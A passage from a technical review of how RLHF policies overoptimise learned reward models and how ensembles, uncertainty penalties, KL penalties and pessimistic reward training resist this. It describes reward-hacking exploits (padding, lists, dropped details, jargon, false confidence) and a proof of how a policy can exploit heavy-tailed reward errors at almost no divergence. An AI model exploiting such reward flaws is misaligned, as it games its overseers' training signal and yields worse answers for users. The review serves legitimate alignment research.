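The result is the mean when β is very large, because the penalty stops the adversary from changing anything, and it falls to the minimum as β approaches zero and the penalty disappears. If the scores follow a bell curve, the formula reduces exactly to the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

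The table shows each rule's result for this response and for another that scores 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Both have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, calculated by dividing by the number of models, as Coste and colleagues do.

| Rule | Scores 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | Scores 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | −2.00 | 1.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Variance penalty, λ = 1 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
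| Formula, β = 10 | 1.78 | 1.82 |
| Formula, β = 1 | −0.42 | 1.22 |
| Formula, β = 0.1 | −1.84 | 1.02 |

The variance penalty treats one unusually low score the same as one unusually high score. With λ = 1, it gives the second response −2, although no model scores that response below 1. Hahami and colleagues estimate the variance by dividing by K − 1 instead of K, which raises the variance to 5 and lowers the first response's score to −3, also below every model's score. The exact formula always gives a score between the minimum and the mean. They still recommend the variance version as the default, because a handful of models gives little information about the shape of a distribution. With five models, even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71%.

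The same paper shows that uncertainty alone doesn't require pessimism. A standard Bayesian reading of the training objective, with KL coefficient β, gives +β · log E[ exp( r / β ) ], which raises the reward of uncertain responses. At β = 1, the response with the dissenting model would get 2.78 instead of −0.42. The minus sign comes from choosing to guard against the worst case. Hahami and colleagues also choose, for simplicity, to set the adversary's β equal to the policy's KL coefficient.

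### The first test on language models

Coste's team was the first to test ensembles against overoptimisation in language models. The team copied the gold-model design of Gao and colleagues. Its gold model was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on human preferences, which labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion. People often disagree about which response is better, so in one version of the experiment the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels.

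Each ensemble consisted of five reward models trained on the same data. The models differed only in the order of the data and the random starting weights of the layer that outputs the score. They can therefore share any error in the data.

With best-of-N and N up to 12,500, all three rules beat the average single reward model. For the 44-million-parameter proxies, the final gold score was up to about 30% higher with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. These percentages depend on where the reward scale has its zero, so the shape of the curves is more informative. With noisy labels, the gold score still fell at large N when the rule was the mean, but not when it was the minimum or the variance penalty.

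The good results for the mean suggest that part of the benefit came from averaging rather than pessimism. Averaging five scores with fully independent errors would cut the standard deviation of the error by a factor of about 2.2, which by itself weakens the winner's curse.

PPO was harder to protect than best-of-N. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a β of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score. One likely reason PPO was harder to protect is that it can move towards responses that the reference policy would almost never write, where even the lowest of five extrapolated scores may be too high. Best-of-N only chooses among responses that the reference policy writes.

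Coste and colleagues also tracked how much the reward models disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance between models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean reward, but only by about 20% with a variance penalty of λ = 0.1. A policy trained on the mean evidently comes to produce outputs on which the models disagree. Four models worked better than three, and adding a fifth made little difference. Ensembles also beat a single model when the reward models were larger and when there was more or less data, although most of the PPO curves come from a single run.

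These settings are far from the default that the 2026 derivation suggests. At β = 0.01, the default would be λ = 50, 500 times the value in the disagreement test. For the five scores in the example, it would give a reward of −198, while the exact formula would give −1.98, almost the same as the minimum. Hahami and colleagues suspect that a freely chosen λ compensates for ensembles whose variance doesn't match their real error.

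### Worst case for a response or for a policy

The minimum rule takes the lowest score for each response, and that score can come from a different model each time, so a policy's average can be lower than it would be under any single model. Suppose model A scores a policy's responses to two prompts 3 and −2, while model B scores them −2 and 3. The minimum rule gives the policy an average of −2, but its average under either model is 0.5. If one of the two models is right, the minimum rule's average is 2.5 too low.

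Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, take the worst case over whole reward models instead. They then mix it with the result under the model they trust most:

(1 − λ) · (average under the trusted model) + λ · (average under the worst model)

Their own λ is the weight on the trusted model. They reject the pure worst case, λ = 1, because it tends to produce a policy that is mediocre everywhere and it depends heavily on which models are in the set. To save memory, they use one network with several output heads. Each head returns a mean and a standard deviation, and the head with the smallest standard deviation supplies the trusted score.

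In a toy problem with eight prompts and eight possible responses, PPO on a single reward model did not find the best policy, even though the labels were perfect. PPO did find it with three more reward models and λ set to 0.6. Yan and colleagues attribute the single model's failure to gaps in the data and disturbances in training.

### Uncertainty from the last layer

Running five reward models during training takes a lot of memory, and a developer who has room for them could often use one larger and better model instead. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, get the uncertainty from a single model. The last layer of a reward model computes the score as w · e(x, y), where e(x, y) is a list of features and w a list of weights. The features draw on the pretrained model's general knowledge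 of language. The weights come only from the preference data, so the researchers locate the uncertainty there and measure it with the formula from the linear case:

u(x, y) = b · √( eᵀ M⁻¹ e )

The constant b sets the size of the set of plausible weights. If developers invert M once before training, each response with d features needs only about d² operations and no second model.

The justification assumes an infinitely wide network. A further weakness is that M adds up the features of all the responses in the dataset, whereas the version by Zhu and colleagues adds up the differences in features between the two responses in each pair. A feature that both responses in every pair share therefore counts as well covered in M, although no comparison has tested its weight.

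The team's training method, AdvPO, chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. It also subtracts the score of reference responses, which can be answers that people approved or answers from the starting model:

minimum over plausible w of { E[ w · e(x, y) ] − E[ w · e(x, y_ref) ] }

The usual KL penalty applies as well. The minimisation has an exact solution. Let g be the average features of the policy's responses minus the average features of the reference responses. The worst case then lowers the policy's average reward, relative to the references, by

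b · √( gᵀ M⁻¹ g )

Subtracting the score of a fixed reference response ordinarily doesn't change the optimal policy. It can here, because the same weights score both the policy's responses and the references, so an error that raises both scores cancels out. The penalty is zero when the policy's average features match those of the references. If the references are reasonably good, this keeps the pessimism from making the policy worse than them. The reference vector in Zhu's method serves much the same purpose.

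AdvPO is less pessimistic than a penalty on each response. For example, suppose the only uncertain weight is the one for headings, which could be wrong by 1 in either direction. Compared with the references, the policy adds a heading to half of its responses and removes one from the other half. A penalty on each response subtracts 1 every time. AdvPO subtracts nothing, because no single error in the weight could make the policy's average reward too high relative to the references. AdvPO therefore protects only the average, and individual responses can still be overrated.

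Zhang and colleagues first checked the uncertainty estimate against a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The proxy and policy each had 7 billion parameters. The estimated uncertainty rose as PPO widened the gap between proxy and gold scores. The uncertainty from an ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models, similar in total size, tracked the gap less well. On summaries, it didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't help.

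They then trained on real human preferences for two tasks, summarising posts and holding a helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 tended to favour responses based on the order it saw them, so they supplemented its judgements with human labelling. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that AdvPO won and lost; the rest were ties.

| AdvPO against | Summaries, won / lost | Dialogue, won / lost |
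|---|---|---|
| PPO | 75 / 18 | 31 / 20 |
| PPO with reference responses | 55 / 39 | 35.5 / 25 |
| Same uncertainty, charged per response | 67 / 30 | 36 / 24.5 |
| Ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models | 77 / 20 | 43 / 30.5 |
| AdvPO without reference responses | 74 / 17 | 36.5 / 30.5 |

On summaries, much of AdvPO's advantage over PPO seems to come from the reference responses. Its lead is 57 points, but this shrinks to 16 when PPO gets the references too. Without them, AdvPO loses to the full method by about as much as PPO does. The references for summaries were of high quality, while those for dialogues varied, which is consistent with the smaller margins on dialogues. A developer without good reference responses should therefore expect less from the method.

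### Distance from familiar responses

Another cheap signal is how far a response's features lie from those of ordinary responses. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, measure this with the Mahalanobis distance. Let m be the average features of the starting model's responses and S the matrix that describes how those features vary. The reward becomes

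r′ = r − λ · √( (e − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (e − m) )

Dividing by S makes the distance relative to normal variation. If one feature usually varies by 1 and another by 0.1, a shift of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first and 5 in the second.

This penalty falls between a KL penalty and an uncertainty estimate. Like the KL penalty, it measures distance from the reference policy and doesn't depend on which responses people compared. But it measures that distance in features instead of probabilities, so an unusual wording of a familiar kind of answer adds only a small penalty. Miao and colleagues prove that, in their feature space, the penalty is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning.

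Their method depends on a reward model called InfoRM, which compresses each response into a small set of features. Training penalises it for keeping information that doesn't help predict people's preferences. In this compressed space, responses that GPT-4 had flagged as reward hacking were far from the starting model's responses, while normal ones stayed close. The pattern held across four language models and fifteen datasets. The researchers did not find it in standard reward models, so a developer can't simply add the distance penalty to an existing one.

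With Llama2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, InfoRM with the distance penalty won 28% of comparisons against InfoRM alone and lost 24% on prompts that test helpfulness. On prompts that test harmlessness, it won 39% and lost 16%. Against InfoRM with a KL penalty, it won 57% to 13% on helpfulness but only 30% to 24% on harmlessness. Most of the gain over ensembles came from InfoRM itself rather than the distance penalty. On the helpfulness prompts, InfoRM alone beat the minimum rule by 44% to 18%, and adding the penalty changed this only to 46% to 17%.

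### Averaging the models themselves

Developers can also train several reward models and average their weights into one. The best-known version is WARM, short for weight-averaged reward models. If the models differ only in a linear last layer, the merged model's score is exactly the mean of the separate scores. If they differ in deeper layers, it is only approximately the mean. Scoring a response then takes no more compute than with a single reward model, but there are no separate scores from which to take a minimum or calculate a variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues describe this as trading information about the distribution for robustness. Weight averaging isn't pessimistic in the sense used here, because it makes the estimate steadier without lowering it where data are thin.

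Miao and colleagues tested WARM and all three ensemble rules. The table shows how often a policy trained with InfoRM, without the distance penalty, beat each of them on the helpfulness prompts. A lower number means a stronger opponent.

| Opponent | Llama2-7B | Llama3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, mean | 49.2% | 37.3% | 40.3% | 34.8% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 44.0% | 36.1% | 55.5% | 46.2% |
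| Ensemble, variance penalty | 48.7% | 37.5% | 49.7% | 44.9% |
| WARM | 61.1% | 46.8% | 59.8% | 58.2% |

WARM was the weakest of the four on every model, both on this set of prompts and on the other three. The comparison is indirect, since these policies were not tested against each other, but it suggests that WARM saves computation at the expense of performance. Among the ensemble rules, the minimum did best on the two Llama models, while the plain mean did best on Mistral and Qwen, where pessimism appears to have done more harm than good.

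In *UMM-RM*, Fu (not the Fu who led the PAR experiments) and Xue (2026) try to make merging more robust. They copy parts of one network into eight experts, train these together on preference data, and merge them into a single model. One expert is always active and gets a fixed weight of 0.75 in the merger. In PPO runs with a small, 1.1-billion-parameter reward model, the versions that used four or six of the other experts at a time generally reached higher gold scores than WARM and all three ensemble rules.

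Even so, the gold score declined after its peak. With six experts, the gold score under the merged model peaked higher than under the unmerged one and then fell, while the score under the unmerged model generally kept rising. The 1.1-billion-parameter reward models in these runs were weak. The ordinary one matched people's preferences in only 44.6% of helpfulness comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best merged one in 57.6%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the base model, the figures were 65.8% and 67.2%. The methods may well rank differently with a reward model good enough to deploy.

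## Which exploits does an uncertainty penalty miss, and which good answers does it punish?

An uncertainty penalty misses an exploit when the reward estimate appears certain but is wrong, and it penalises a good response when that response is merely unusual. The table shows both errors with invented numbers.

| Response | True reward | Score | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
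| Concise, familiar answer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Padded, familiar answer | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Unusual answer that is better | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Unusual nonsense | −2 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |

The raw score ranks the nonsense answer first. The penalty moves it below both familiar answers, as intended, but also puts the padded answer first and the best answer last.

### How different do the reward models have to be?

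The ensembles that Coste's team tested shared their training data and their pretrained network, so their members could easily share errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether more variety among the members helps. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The runs differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. A "fine-tuning ensemble" has five members from the same pretraining run, while a "pretraining ensemble" has five members from different runs.

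The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, replying as a helpful assistant, and summarising articles without contradicting or adding to the source. For the first two, the reward models learned from human comparisons, so their scores have no common zero point. If model A's scores for a prompt are all far above model B's, the minimum always comes from B, and the ensemble behaves like B alone. Eisenstein and his co-authors therefore added a loss term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, describes this step as crucial but often overlooked.

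The 3-billion-parameter reward models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons of summaries, averaging 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each picked the best of 16 summaries, they chose the same one only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed and 57% if it was the same. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored its choice 2.21 points above an average summary. Models with the same pretraining scored that choice 1.96 points above average, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points above. Varying only the fine-tuning seed therefore revealed about half as much overestimation as varying the pretraining.

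The next table shows how often the selected response beat one from the starting model, as judged by a larger T5 reward model. Each reward model used for selection had 3 billion parameters.

| Reward | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean | 87.3% | 80.5% |
| Fine-tuning ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 87.2% | 78.8% |
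| Pretraining ensemble, mean | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Pretraining ensemble, mean minus standard deviation | 89.5% | 79.7% |
| Pretraining ensemble, minimum | 88.3% | 79.2% |

Averaging reward models helped, and varying their pretraining helped further, but subtracting their disagreement slightly lowered the win rate in every comparison. With the smallest reward models, however, the pessimistic rules beat the mean by about a point on summaries.

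Reinforcement learning was a harder test for the ensembles. With 220-million-parameter reward models and a KL coefficient β of 0.03, the judged reward for summaries was −0.46 with a single model and −0.34 with the mean of a pretraining ensemble. Lowering β to 0.01 let the policy drift further, and the judged reward fell to −1.78 with the single model and −0.82 with the ensemble, so the ensemble reduced the decline but did not prevent it.

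### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that persisted even with pretraining ensembles. The assistant began to answer in lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the passages they copied from the post also became twice as long. Article summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary with few details contains little that can be wrong.

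The researchers plotted these changes for policies trained on the ensemble's mean, so the plots don't directly test a penalty. But their explanation also applies to penalties. If every member overrates lists by a similar amount, subtracting the disagreement removes almost nothing, and even the lowest score is too high.

These shared errors did not all come from the labels. People's preferred summaries were slightly longer than the rejected ones, which gave the reward models some basis for favouring length. But lists appeared in about 8% of both preferred and rejected replies, and still ended up in roughly half of the trained policy's replies. Eisenstein and his co-authors suggest that the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong way once the policy had moved far from the training data. This is a more serious failure for pessimism than a biased label, because the penalty is supposed to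 catch responses far from the data.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show why disagreement can't reveal such errors. Suppose each of K models makes an error c + d_k, where c is common to all of them and d_k is its own, and all these parts are independent. Then

- variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(d) / K
- expected disagreement = Var(d) · (K − 1) / K

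The second line does not contain the shared error c. If five models have Var(c) = 1 and Var(d) = 0.25, their disagreement is 0.2 and their mean score is typically wrong by about 1. Five other models with Var(c) = 0 and Var(d) = 1.25 are just as inaccurate individually and disagree five times as much, but their mean is typically wrong by only 0.5. A penalty based on disagreement would therefore be larger for the more reliable ensemble.

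No method that uses only the models' scores can detect an error that all the models share. If five models all give a padded answer 2.5, the answer may deserve 2.5, or it may deserve 1.5 and all five overrate it by 1. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes outside evidence, such as a checkable answer or a fresh human judgement.

### A bias with plenty of evidence

Length is the standard example of an exploit that is already present in the training data. Suppose people choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. A reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss learns to score the longer answer higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If each model estimated this bias from its own 10,000 comparisons, the estimates would have a standard deviation of only 0.02. With λ = 1.5, the penalty reduces the bias by 0.03, from 0.20 to 0.17. At β = 0.1, the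 policy would favour the longer answer by a factor of 5.5 instead of 7.4. More comparisons from the same people would shrink the penalty without reducing the bias.

Real preference data show tilts of this kind. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a consistent but modest preference for longer answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people choose between chatbots' answers, warns that voters may favour longer and more confident answers even when the information is no better. Some of this preference is legitimate. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often rate thorough answers higher and sometimes ask for them, so a reward that ignored length could also be wrong.

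In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they differed mainly in one feature, such as padding, jargon or vagueness. They tested three commercial models as judges and four reward models, which had 2 to 27 billion parameters and were built on two model families but were all trained on the same preference data. Across five features, the models' choices conflicted with the majority of human judges in 39.4% of cases. A strong reward model was more likely to choose answers with more of a feature (an average correlation of +0.36), while people were slightly less likely to choose them (−0.12). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time.

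The errors therefore persisted across different architectures and sizes, although these averages don't show how often all four reward models erred on the same pair. Bharadwaj's team then added training pairs in which the padded or vague version was labelled as worse, and retraining on them cut disagreement with human majorities to 32.5%.

A designer who knows about a bias can also penalise it directly, but the policy may then exploit a different one. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The responses became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. Neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy occurred without the length penalty. The reward model had presumably favoured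 confident answers all along, and an uncertainty penalty would not have caught this bias if the training data supported it equally well.

### Do more varied judges share fewer errors?

In 2026 tests, Afrin and Shihab found that four judge models were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, because their errors had an average correlation of about 0.56. However, they measured those errors against another learned judge, and they prove that independent noise in that judge's scores looks exactly like an error shared by all four. The true figure could therefore be higher than 1.5.

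A second test used school mathematics problems, where a program can check the answer. A small model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and the judges selected one. Five judges together picked a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did. No way of combining the judges' scores, including an uncertainty penalty, clearly beat the plain mean. The small model solved only about 3% of the problems, so the test could have missed a modest difference.

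In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy trained against several evaluator models learned flawed patterns of reasoning that most of them rated highly. Using several evaluators instead of one made the reward smoother, but late in training the reward kept rising while accuracy on school mathematics fell.

Fu and Xue found that merged experts generally beat ordinary ensembles, but they trained their gold model on the same preference data as the proxies, so a bias in the labels would raise both scores. When GPT-4.1 nano compared the resulting policies' responses, the experts' extra variety made little difference. The six-expert version won 22.0% of comparisons against the mean of an ordinary ensemble and lost 17.6%, and the four-expert version won 11.8% and lost 17.1%.

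*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains under a proxy reward carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the starting model's responses. Averaging an ensemble of reward models can't bring the proxy closer to the true reward than the members' shared error allows.

Better calibration doesn't solve the problem either. *RewardUQ* compares four methods: small ensembles of output layers, ensembles of lightweight adapters, random dropout, and a Bayesian last layer. No method was best throughout, and starting from a network already trained as a reward model mattered more than the choice of method. In the two base models examined in detail, the predicted probabilities were usually within a few percentage points of the observed ones. But calibration only measures agreement with the labels, so a calibrated model can reproduce their biases. If people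 choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, a perfectly calibrated model predicts 55%. The comparison also doesn't include reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how reliable the estimates remain once a policy is optimised against them.

### The unusual answer that is better

In the table at the start of this section, the unusual answer is better than the concise one by 1, and its score is correct. Its penalty of 1.5 puts it behind by 0.5. At β = 0.1, a policy that was equally likely to write either answer at first would end up writing the concise answer about 148 times as often as the unusual one.

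A little data on the better answer would correct this. If the penalty shrinks as 1/√(n + 1) after n observations, it falls to 0.87 after two, and the better answer then scores higher than the concise one. After nine it falls to 0.47, and the better answer also scores higher than the padded one. But a policy trained with the penalty hardly ever writes the better answer, so developers who collect new comparisons from its responses will rarely get those observations.

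Developers could instead ask people to judge the responses with the highest uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. The study also found that estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to actual error. If that weak relationship holds more widely, many penalties fall on answers whose scores are accurate.

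An uncertainty penalty puts a good answer at a disadvantage when the data covers it less well than other answers to the same prompt. For example, a question in Welsh could have an answer in Welsh, which resembles little in the data, and one in English, which resembles a great deal. The penalty would then favour the English answer. It would also favour a conventional proof over a correct but unconventional one. A topic that few people ask about isn't necessarily at a disadvantage, because a penalty that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels. A minority preference isn't necessarily uncertain either. If thousands of comparisons show that 90% of people prefer formal answers, every reward model will confidently score informal ones lower, even without a penalty.

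Some methods also estimate how much people disagree, and a designer may include that disagreement in the penalty. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't remove that part of the penalty, so a response that divides opinion would still be penalised.

No published study seems to have measured whether uncertainty penalties disadvantage minority preferences. *RewardUQ* mainly compares methods, datasets and model sizes, not groups of people or languages. The real user queries that Bharadwaj and colleagues used were in English, and Afrin and Shihab say they did not test other languages. The argument that these penalties disadvantage minority preferences, less common languages and novel solutions rests on how the penalty is calculated, not on observed harm.

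The closest evidence compares types of prompt. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models under identical conditions and measured how much their scores for the preferred answer varied. The median variance was 3.81 for chat prompts and 5.14 for safety prompts, so a variance penalty would be about 35% larger for a typical preferred answer to a safety prompt than to a chat prompt. The preferred answer could still win, because the worse answer to the same prompt may be penalised just as much. Some of the variance may also come from the arbitrary constant that each model adds to its scores.

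Too strong a penalty can stop learning. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025), PPO worked best with a penalty strength of λ = 10, while at λ = 50 the policy failed to explore or learn a stable strategy. Strong KL penalties can cause similar over-pessimism.

### When a missed gain is the cheaper mistake

Defenders of pessimism can reply that passing over a good answer does less harm than accepting an exploit. In the opening example, the penalty lowers true reward by 1.5 points when it rejects the best answer in favour of the padded one, but raises it by 3.5 points when it rejects the nonsense. Suppose the samples always include the first three answers, and also include the nonsense for a share q of prompts. Choosing by the raw score then gives an average true reward of 3 − 5q, while choosing by the penalised score always gives 1.5. The penalty raises the average if q is above 30%.

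The penalty helps more when the exploit is more harmful. If the exploit had a true reward of −20, for instance because it deleted the user's files, the penalty would raise true reward once q passed 6.5%. If the exploit were a dull answer with a true reward of 1, q would have to exceed 75%. The penalty also helps more under stronger optimisation. An exploit that makes up 1% of the policy's responses appears in about 15% of sets of 16 samples and 63% of sets of 100. With the exploit's original true reward, the penalty would therefore lower true reward with 16 samples and raise it with 100.

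The defence relies on the familiar answer being an acceptable fallback. For a patient with a rare disease, the familiar answer may describe the common disease that resembles it, in which case rejecting the unusual answer is the severe error. The policy can also improve on average while, if the false alarms all affect speakers of one language, those users get worse answers nearly every time.

The defence also doesn't protect against exploits that the penalty can't detect. If padding is the only exploit among the samples, choosing by the raw score returns the best answer, worth 3, while choosing by the penalised score returns the padded one, worth 1.5. Raising λ wouldn't help, because the padded answer has no uncertainty to penalise.

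## Can pessimism be trained into the reward model, so that no KL penalty is needed?

In the experiments by Coste's team, pessimistic ensembles stopped PPO from overoptimising only when combined with a small KL penalty. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, argue that developers can drop the penalty if they train the reward model itself to be pessimistic. They also consider the penalty harmful because it rules out good policies that are far from the reference policy.

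### Distance as a stand-in for doubt

A KL penalty is already a form of pessimism. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of method. One lowers an estimate where there is little data. The other, called "proximal", keeps the policy near the one that produced the data, as a KL penalty does. The paper describes the second kind as a trivial special case of the first.

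For a single response, the KL-penalised reward is

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

Suppose the reference policy writes a response 0.1% of the time and the trained policy writes it half the time. The KL penalty on that response is β · log 500, or about 6.2β, no matter how many similar responses people have compared. If the trained policy instead doubles the share of padded answers from 30% to 60%, the penalty is only about 0.7β, even if the reward model overrates padding. The same β can therefore penalize a good policy too much and a bad one too little.

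*Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) reports several runs in which the KL penalty was too weak to stop the learned reward and the true reward from moving in opposite directions during training.

### Exploits that cost almost no divergence

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. Extreme errors are then rare, but not rare enough for the penalty to prevent a policy from exploiting them.

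The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like the reference policy. It takes all the responses with scores above some high threshold t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is any number one likes. These responses score at least t, so they add about c or more to the average reward. If P(t) was their original probability, the divergence from the reference policy is roughly

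(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) )

Raising t makes the first factor smaller and the logarithm larger. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the product shrinks to zero. The table shows the divergence for c = 10 with a heavy tail, P(t) = 1/t³, and then with a light tail, P(t) = e^(−t).

| Threshold t | New probability of extreme scores | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, exponential tail |
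|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. The policy's divergence from the reference policy is about 10 with the exponential tail but almost zero with the heavy tail. In the last row, the policy behaves like the reference policy in 99.999% of its responses. When the divergence is this small and true reward is not heavy-tailed, average true reward stays close to the reference policy's, however high the proxy reward rises.

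The exact solution for KL-penalised training does not exist when the score is heavy-tailed, because its normalising constant Z(x), the reference policy's average of exp( r / β ), is infinite at every β. No policy is best, since another always has a higher penalised reward. Kwa and colleagues show that the construction applies to language models, because a language model can produce any distribution over complete responses and its reward depends only on the complete text.

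Whether real reward models have such errors is a separate question. A model with a limited context length has finitely many inputs, so its scores are bounded, but their distribution could still look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. Kwa's team sampled 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were close to a bell curve. A smaller reward model's scores for 30,000 random token strings were also close to a bell curve, but Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous.

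The team also searched for strings that Starling would greatly overrate. A policy that used the best of these strings 1% of the time would have gained less than 0.03 points of average reward at a KL divergence of 13.35, which is a large divergence for so small a gain. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs, so heavy tails remain a theoretical danger, but nobody has demonstrated them in a language reward model.

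Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed, true reward rises without limit as β approaches zero. The result requires errors to be independent of true quality, not just unbiased. In one of their counterexamples, true quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes random errors only for responses with a quality between −1 and 1. Selecting for ever higher scores then returns overrated responses with a quality of at most 1, instead of ever better ones. The researchers think that some dependence between error and quality explains why the gold score fell in the experiments by Gao's team, and they conclude that the KL penalty can't be the whole reason RLHF works.

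A bounded reward avoids the heavy-tail failure, which is another argument for the sigmoids and caps described earlier. The bound has to apply to each response. If a designer applies the sigmoid to the policy's average reward instead, the policy can raise that average with a few extreme responses at almost no divergence, and it then gains nothing from improving its ordinary responses. Bounding can also be wrong for the task: an agent that trades stocks needs to account for rare, huge losses, and a clipped reward would teach it to ignore them.

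### Training the reward model against an exploiter

Xu's group leaves the policy's training unconstrained and instead changes the reward model. Their method, PET (short for pessimistic reward fine-tuning), starts from an ordinary reward model and trains it in a contest with a policy that exploits it. Write V_r(π) for the average score that reward model r gives to the responses of policy π, and L(r) for its average Bradley–Terry loss on the comparisons. The contest is

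minimum over r, maximum over π, of L(r) + λ · ( V_r(π) − V_r(π_ref) )

Training pushes the policy toward responses that r scores highly. It also pushes the reward model to reduce the policy's score advantage over the reference policy, but L(r) penalizes a reward model that contradicts the comparisons. λ is the strength of pessimism.

Contests of this kind are usually unstable, since each side keeps adapting to the other. Xu and colleagues avoid training the policy at all by restricting it to best-of-N with a fixed base policy. Among all ways of picking one response from the same N samples, the one that scores highest under r is, by definition, to pick the response that r scores highest. The maximum therefore has a known answer, and only a minimisation remains:

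minimum over r of L(r) + λ · ( V_r(best-of-N using r) − V_r(π_ref) )

Each training step then works as follows:

1. For a batch of prompts, the base policy writes N responses each, and the current reward model picks its favourite.
2. The reference policy writes one response to each prompt.
3. The reward model's weights move so as to lower the favourite's score relative to the reference response, while also reducing the loss on a batch of human comparisons.

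The gradient doesn't have to account for how the selection itself would change, because the favourite is already the maximum.

Suppose people prefer response A to response B 73% of the time, best-of-N always picks A, and the reference policy writes B. Ordinary training gives A a reward about 0.99 higher than B's, which corresponds to the 73% preference. PET's objective is lowest when the predicted preference is 73% minus λ. With λ = 0.1, the value Xu's team used, the predicted preference is 63% and A's lead in reward falls to 0.53.

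If A appears in no comparisons, none of them directly limits how far its score can fall, and the score drops until best-of-N picks another response. In a neural network, though, lowering A's score also lowers the scores of similar responses, so comparisons involving those responses limit the drop. PET therefore has the effect of an uncertainty penalty without calculating uncertainty. It needs one reward model, while the ensembles in the earlier experiments needed three to five.

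### What the theorem requires

Xu and colleagues prove that best-of-N on the trained reward model does nearly as well as best-of-N on any other reward model, under two main assumptions. The first is that the network can represent the true reward and that people's choices follow this reward according to the Bradley–Terry model. The second is that the data cover the policy used for comparison. Coverage fails if some candidate reward model agrees with the true reward on all the compared pairs but misjudges how much better that policy is than the reference policy.

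If all rewards lie between −R and R, and C measures how poorly the data cover the competing policy, the shortfall is, with high probability, at most

(1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √(6 · log K) / (4 · √n)

Here n is the number of comparisons, and K grows with the number of distinct reward functions the network can represent. The limit holds for a λ that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so less pessimism is needed with more data. The limit is reassuring about the direction of the effect but much too loose to predict its size. With R = 3, C = 1 and log K = 10, which is very small for a neural network, the limit falls below one point only after about 3 million comparisons.

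The first assumption excludes the biased labels discussed in the previous section. In the example with A and B, PET would still predict a 63% preference for A even if A's only advantage were its length.

### PPO without a KL penalty

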